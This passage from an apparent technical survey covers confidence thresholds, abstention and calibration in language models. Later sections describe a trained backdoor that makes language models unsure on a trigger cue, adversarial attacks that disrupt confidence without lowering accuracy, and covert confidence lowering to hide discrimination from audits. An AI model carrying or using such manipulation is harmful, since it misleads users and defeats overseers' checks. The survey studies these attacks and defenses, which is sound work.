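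The clearer advantage of a threshold is that a developer can adjust coverage at any time by moving it, whereas retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining changed coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases. The threshold needs recalibration after any further training, however. Training for accuracy often made Llama-3.1-8B's log-probability and semantic entropy worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, while a probe refitted to the new model held up better.

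Some models already abstain on their own when their confidence falls below a rough threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions and recorded the temperature-scaled probability of each answer it chose. They then asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. The recorded probability predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. Abstention became gradually more likely as this probability fell, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77%.

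To test whether confidence causes abstention, researchers altered the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B along a direction that separates confident from unconfident answers. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they lowered confidence as far as they tried, and 7.0% of the time when they raised it.

GPT-4o was poor at deciding which questions to skip. It abstained on 56.6% of them, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. The AUROC of its answer probability was 0.90. If that held on these questions, using an external threshold on that probability to accept the same share of answers would have given at least 81% accuracy. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o because the prompt included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option.

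Stating a threshold in the prompt gives only loose control. Setting aside a small effect of difficulty, the fitted point at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain was

instructed threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percent. At 80% confidence, this gives a threshold of about 46%, so GPT-4o often abstained even when its confidence was well above the level in the instruction. With the same prompt, Gemma almost never abstained until the stated threshold was above 80%, and Kumaran and colleagues had to reword the prompt to get a usable response.

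### A rule for both errors and unfamiliar inputs

If a system should reject both likely errors and unfamiliar inputs, a fixed threshold on confidence is generally not the best rule. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the optimal rule for classifiers. Let c_in be the cost of rejecting a familiar input, c_out the cost of accepting an unfamiliar one, and 1 − c_in − c_out the cost of a wrong answer on a familiar one. P_in(x) and P_out(x) are the probabilities of the input x under the familiar and unfamiliar sources, and e is the chance of error if x is familiar. The costs of the two decisions are then in proportion to

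accept: (1 − c_in − c_out) · e · P_in(x) + c_out · P_out(x)

reject: c_in · P_in(x)

Rejecting is cheaper when the first line is larger. Dividing both by P_in(x) gives the rule:

reject when (1 − c_in − c_out) · e + c_out · P_out(x)/P_in(x) > c_in

If c_out is zero, only the chance of error matters, as in Chow's rule. If c_in and c_out add up to 1, only the density ratio P_out(x)/P_in(x) matters. The table applies the rule to three invented inputs, with c_in = 0.1 and c_out = 0.2.

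| Input | Chance of error, e | Density ratio | Left side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary | 10% | 0.05 | 0.08 | accept |
| B: familiar but hard | 20% | 0.01 | 0.142 | reject |
| C: unfamiliar, with a confident answer | 2% | 1 | 0.214 | reject |

No confidence threshold can make these three decisions, because the classifier is more confident about C than about A.

Confidence can rank inputs in the wrong order. Suppose a classifier has only two labels, "cat" and "dog". One blurry photograph has a 45% chance of showing a cat, 5% a dog and 50% an airplane. Another has chances of 50%, 40% and 10%. The classifier rescales the cat and dog chances to total 100%, so it gives "cat" 90% in the first photograph and 56% in the second. A confidence threshold would reject the second photograph first, although the first is five times as likely to show an airplane.

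The rule penalizes every accepted unfamiliar input, even if the answer is right. For a summarizer or translator, where only errors matter, the density ratio is still useful because the model's confidence mainly reflects familiar data. Let k be the odds that the input is unfamiliar, and e′ the error rate on unfamiliar inputs like it. The overall chance of error is then

(e + k · e′) / (1 + k)

For input C, with even odds (k = 1), the chance of error is 16% if the model is wrong on 30% of such unfamiliar inputs, but 3.5% if it is wrong on 5% of them. A translator that handles legal text well should therefore accept it, however unfamiliar it is.

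A developer has to estimate the density ratio, usually without examples of the unfamiliar inputs the system will receive. Narasimhan and colleagues combined classifier confidence with existing OOD scores and measured the weighted risk averaged over rejection rates, where lower is better. On a mix of ImageNet photographs and celebrity faces, the risk was 0.241 for confidence alone. It fell to 0.145 with one of the OOD scores but rose to 0.337 with another, so a bad estimate of the ratio can be worse than none. The percentile score that Ren and colleagues used for summaries combines the same two kinds of evidence more simply.

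Li and colleagues proposed separate thresholds for familiarity and for trust in the label. They found clear gains when unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but only marginal gains when they were similar. Their comparison also favors two thresholds by design, because it uses the best pair for the test data, and a pair can always match a single threshold by setting the other to accept everything. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) uses a likelihood ratio between correct and wrong predictions, whatever kind of shift caused the errors, instead of splitting the problem in two.

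Keeping the two scores separate can also help a system choose its response. If a familiar input is ambiguous, like the date 03/04/2021, the system should ask the writer, because a larger model has no more information about what the writer meant. If the input is unfamiliar but clear, the writer may have nothing to add, and a system trained on that kind of input is a better choice.

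## Confident errors and manipulated confidence

Any measure triggered by a low score misses wrong outputs that have high scores. Because of these confident errors, no threshold on the same score can reduce selective risk below a certain level.

### The risk floor

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 outputs, and 900 are right. Of the 100 wrong ones, 80 tend to have low scores. The other 20 have scores distributed exactly like those of the right outputs, so any threshold accepts the same share of these 20 as of the right outputs.

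| Threshold | Right outputs accepted | Confident errors accepted | Other errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 20 | 80 | 10.0% |
| Loose | 810 | 18 | 16 | 4.0% |
| Strict | 450 | 10 | 0 | 2.2% |
| Very strict | 90 | 2 | 0 | 2.2% |

Let r be the share of outputs that are right, w the share that are confident errors, and a the share of both that the threshold accepts. Once the other errors are gone, a cancels out:

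selective risk = a·w / (a·w + a·r) = w / (w + r)

Moving from the strict threshold to the very strict one discards 360 correct outputs without any benefit. Tightening the threshold can even increase the risk if the confident errors score higher than most correct outputs. If all 20 errors scored above the strict threshold, the risk there would be 20/470, or 4.3%.

The floor is also hard to measure because it appears at thresholds that few outputs pass. Two errors among 92 accepted outputs give a 95% upper bound of nearly 7% on the error rate. A developer with a strict target should therefore label several hundred high-scoring outputs instead of spreading the same effort over all outputs. Phillips and colleagues measured some floors far above 2%, but they tested only short answers and leave open whether long answers and multi-step reasoning behave the same way.

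Reducing the error that remains after confidence filtering requires a signal other than the output's probability, such as a correctness probe. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) propose another in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*. They switch off parts of the network's attention and measure how much the resulting versions disagree, which gives a single network something similar to an ensemble's disagreement term. On questions whose answers are in a supplied text, using this signal roughly halved the remaining error. It helps much less when the model has to recall the answer.

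### Wrong answers from models that can give the right one

It is tempting to assume that a confidently wrong model simply never learned the right answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, tested for cases where it had. They used trivia questions and Google Search questions, and their test has three steps:

1. Ask each question in a neutral form, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. Keep the questions that the model consistently answers correctly.
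2. Ask again in a slightly different setting, and keep the questions that the model now gets wrong. In one setting, a child wants help with a school project. In the other, two students take a hard test on which guessing pays.
3. Measure the model's certainty in the wrong answer and compare it with a threshold.

They chose the threshold that best separated hallucinations from correct answers, using equal numbers of each. Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations still counted as confident. This held for three measures of certainty: the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most probable token, and semantic entropy. The probability of the whole answer can't exceed that of its first token, so some of these errors would look less confident if scored by sequence log-probability.

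Confident errors tended to occur on the same questions in both settings. Of the trivia questions on which Mistral-7B made a confident error in either setting, 28% had one in both, compared with 5% for equally large random sets of its hallucinations. The larger Gemma 2 27B was about as certain of its hallucinations as Gemma 2 9B, or slightly more so.

The range of 10% to 40% can't be used directly in the formula for the floor, because it is a share of selected errors, not of all outputs. The researchers used prompts they knew would produce hallucinations. They also left out questions the model couldn't answer in the first place, some of which must produce confident errors too.

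Sampling additional answers to the same prompt missed even more of these hallucinations than checking the first token's probability. Rewording the question might work better, since the model had answered the neutral version correctly, but Simhi and colleagues didn't test this as a remedy.

### Three sources of confident errors

*HACK* (2025) sorts hallucinations by how certain the model is and whether it has the relevant knowledge. Sorting the confident hallucinations by cause is more useful for choosing a remedy.

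One cause of confident errors is false or repeated training data. If 90 of every 100 training texts give the wrong year for a battle, a network that matches those frequencies gives that year a probability of 90%. With the year as a single token, that is a log-probability of −0.11. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee correctness when the training data are consistent but inaccurate. Repetition has the same effect, because one false page copied 900 times outweighs 100 independent correct ones. Neither sampling again nor using an ensemble trained on the same texts will help, so the system needs an outside source to check against.

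Another cause is a learned shortcut that the model applies when it shouldn't. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a question asking for the last name of a guitarist called Elvis, the son of an actor. The answer is Perkins, but GPT-4 chose Presley. "Presley" follows "Elvis" so often in text that a model may choose it despite a clue that rules it out. The report doesn't give the probability of GPT-4's answer, so the example doesn't show whether the model was confident. A model can also apply a shortcut to strange inputs, as when a formula solver multiplies the numbers in a fragment with a missing bracket. Shortcuts can cause errors even on inputs close to the training data, whereas the proof that ReLU classifiers become overconfident concerns inputs far from it.

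The third cause is fluent continuation after an early mistake. Each token's probability is conditional on the earlier tokens, including the wrong ones. Suppose a model writes one wrong digit with probability 0.3 and then 200 tokens that follow from it, each with probability 0.999. The log-probabilities sum to −1.40, mostly because of the wrong digit, but their average is only −0.007. A system that scores only the final answer leaves out the wrong digit's low probability.

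Researchers have run into this problem with reasoning models. For *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), they planned to compare token probabilities with correctness, but found the probabilities significantly biased once the reasoning had named an answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), final-answer log-probabilities could be so saturated that the researchers measured them earlier. On two of the datasets, they interrupted the reasoning 95% of the way through and asked for an answer. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports confidence above 0.8 whether or not the answer was right, and only a weak correlation with correctness (0.17).

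Sampling again is most promising for this third kind of error, because a fresh attempt may not repeat the early mistake.

### What later training does to token probabilities

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which gives a base model. They then train it further to follow instructions, please human raters or solve problems. This post-training changes the probabilities that a threshold relies on.

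In 2023, OpenAI reported that the base version of GPT-4 gave probabilities that closely matched its accuracy on a sample of multiple-choice questions from MMLU. After post-training, the probabilities matched its accuracy much less closely.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on some kind of question but right only 60% of the time. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its average loss by about 0.02, and they argue that training to predict text usually makes such easy improvements. To adjust its confidence this way, the model must be able to predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing.

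Training on rewards has no such balance point. If one answer is right on 60% of these questions and another on 40%, a model that gives the first with probability q earns an average reward of

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q)

This is highest at q = 1, so the reward favors full confidence in an answer that is wrong 40% of the time.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the results mostly matched the theory. They measured confidence as the share of 50 sampled answers that had the most common meaning, so their results don't apply directly to sequence log-probability. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered briefly, but many post-trained models were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the one trained with Direct Preference Optimization, which teaches a model to favor the better-rated of two responses, was much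 worse calibrated than the base model or the version fine-tuned only on example answers.

A threshold chosen from observed scores can still work when calibration is poor, as long as right outputs tend to score higher than wrong ones. Post-training would be a more serious problem if it also damaged that ranking.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, studied Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to train reasoning models. GRPO samples several solutions to a problem and makes the ones with above-average rewards more probable. They found that as accuracy rose during training, perplexity became less reliable for distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones for the same problem.

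They show that GRPO's updates in effect increase the average gap in length-normalized log-probability between right and wrong solutions. This average can rise even as the ranking gets worse. Suppose two pairs of solutions have gaps of 0.2 and 0.1, so the right solution scores higher in both. Changing the gaps to 0.9 and −0.1 raises the average from 0.15 to 0.40, but the wrong solution now scores higher in the second pair.

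Their remedy replaces the average gap with a logistic loss for each gap t:

loss = log(1 + e^(−t/τ))

With the constant τ set to 0.1, the losses total 0.44 for the first two gaps and 1.31 for the second two, so minimizing the loss now favors the correct order. On mathematics problems, this improved the ranking by up to 15% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with accuracy similar to GRPO's or better. The theorem is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. It shows that GRPO doesn't guarantee a good ranking, but not that GRPO must make the ranking worse.

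Other measurements gave similar results. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that GRPO made both right and wrong responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more probable and narrowed the gap between their probabilities. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), the calibration error of Qwen3-8B rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

But the effect depends on where in the output a system measures confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways on the same mathematics problems. The first version learned from a larger model's correct solutions. For the second, called distillation here, the larger model supplied targets for each token of the smaller model's own attempts. The third used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. Their confidence score measures how sharply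 peaked the next-token distribution is. The table shows averages over four sets of competition and other problems.

| Further training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, vote among the 10% most confident solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Correct solutions | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |

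The second column shows how well the model's confidence before the first token predicts that it will solve the problem. After reinforcement learning, this confidence predicted success worse than guessing, so a threshold on it would tend to reject the problems the model could solve. Yet the version trained with reinforcement learning was the only one whose confidence in finished solutions clearly helped to pick out good ones.

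That last result seems to conflict with the damage that Wang and colleagues found. The two groups used different scores, models and ways of judging usefulness, so they could both be right. Either way, developers can't tell from the type of training how good the score is, so they have to test it. Most of these measurements come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

Letting a model reason before it answers can also change which score is best calibrated. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Of three measures, a probability score was the best calibrated in 13 of 16 settings without reasoning, while agreement among sampled answers was the best calibrated in 13 of 16 with reasoning.

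### Resetting the threshold

A threshold has to be reset after any change to the model's weights. In one setting that Simhi and colleagues tested, about 20% of Mistral-7B's hallucinations had a certainty of 0.5 or more. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a certainty of 0.9 or more. Keeping a threshold of 0.5 after instruction tuning would therefore let a larger share of hallucinations through.

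Rerunning the held-out inputs and setting the threshold at the same quantile of the new scores restores the intended rate of false rejections. Checking whether the score still separates right from wrong outputs requires newly labeled outputs. The new scores should also come from the model's own responses, because instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026).

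Some commercial interfaces don't return token probabilities. Their users can sample several answers and count how many agree, or ask the model to state its confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence clusters on a few values that right and wrong answers share. A threshold can't separate answers with the same stated confidence, just as it can't separate answers that share a semantic entropy of zero, and this limits how far it can reduce the error rate among accepted answers.

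### Changing confidence without changing answers

Confidence can also be wrong because an attacker has manipulated it. Attacks are usually detected by a drop in accuracy, but an attacker can defeat a confidence threshold without changing any of the model's answers.

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, showed that tiny changes to images can make image classifiers less confident when they are right and more confident when they are wrong. One network's accuracy stayed at 76.0%, but its selective risk, averaged over all levels of coverage, rose from 7% to 46%. The attacker didn't need access to the network's weights for this.

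Averaging several networks partly protected against the attack. For a group of five, the average risk rose from 6% to between 29% and 38%, and the attack had less effect on larger groups. Standard adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data, gave little protection. A practical weakness of the attack is that the attacker has to know, or guess well, which predictions are wrong. Text is also harder to alter imperceptibly than an image, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount.

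Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, studied a backdoor in language models, which is a hidden behavior that someone trains into a model and that a particular cue in the prompt triggers. This backdoor made the model unsure without changing its top answer. With a simple text cue, the attack succeeded on 97% to 100% of multiple-choice questions across four models. A system with a confidence threshold could then reject good answers whenever the cue appeared.

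Three defenses gave Mistral-7B little protection. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time after further training on clean data, 98% after filtering suspicious words out of the prompt, and 77% after removing a fifth of the model's weights. These rates somewhat overstate the practical danger, because Zeng and colleagues count any increase in uncertainty as a success, even one too small to cross a threshold. They also note that the attack would be much harder to carry out on free-form text.

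The attacker has to change the weights, so the most direct precaution is to get models from a trusted source and control who can modify them. This doesn't help if the party who controls the model is misusing it.

### Abstention as a cover for discrimination

A lender that refuses loans to one group risks an investigation. If its model instead assigns low confidence to its predictions for those applicants, the lender can send them into a slow review that many will abandon. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) showed that an operator can train a classifier to give low confidence for a chosen group while keeping its predictions accurate.

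One experiment lowered a credit model's confidence for applicants under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home-improvement loan. The model's accuracy was 91.7% before the change and 91.8% after, so an audit of accuracy alone would not detect the manipulation.

Calibration can expose the manipulation, because a model whose confidence has been artificially lowered is right more often than that confidence implies. Suppose a model reports 60% confidence for 300 applicants. It is correct for 94 of the 100 who were targeted and 120 of the other 200. Its overall accuracy is 71%, 11 points above its stated confidence. The gap is 34 points among the targeted applicants alone, so checking each group separately would be more sensitive, but the auditor would have to know which groups to check.

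The operator may not want to reveal its model to an auditor, and it could lie about the confidence scores. Rabanser and colleagues address both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The check has four steps:

1. The operator commits to one model, which prevents it from swapping in another during the audit.
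2. It runs that model on the auditor's reference data and proves that the predictions really came from it.
3. It sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and proves that, in every bin, accuracy and average confidence differ by less than a public limit.
4. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

Checking every bin matters because an average can hide a large error in a small group. In the credit experiment, the average calibration error rose only from 0.9% to 2.9%, but the error was 11.4% in the bin that contained the manipulated scores.

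The proof relies on reference data, so the manipulation can go unnoticed if those data include few people from the targeted group. A failed check doesn't prove bad intent, since models can be poorly calibrated for innocent reasons. Running time and data transfer are also obstacles. The proof takes under half a second per applicant for the small credit model, but an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per photograph for a model that guesses ages. At that rate, 1,000 photographs would take almost four days.

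Large language models would take far more resources to check, and many would probably fail the check even without manipulation, because ordinary post-training distorts their calibration. An operator could recalibrate the scores first, but the auditor would then have to verify the recalibration too.
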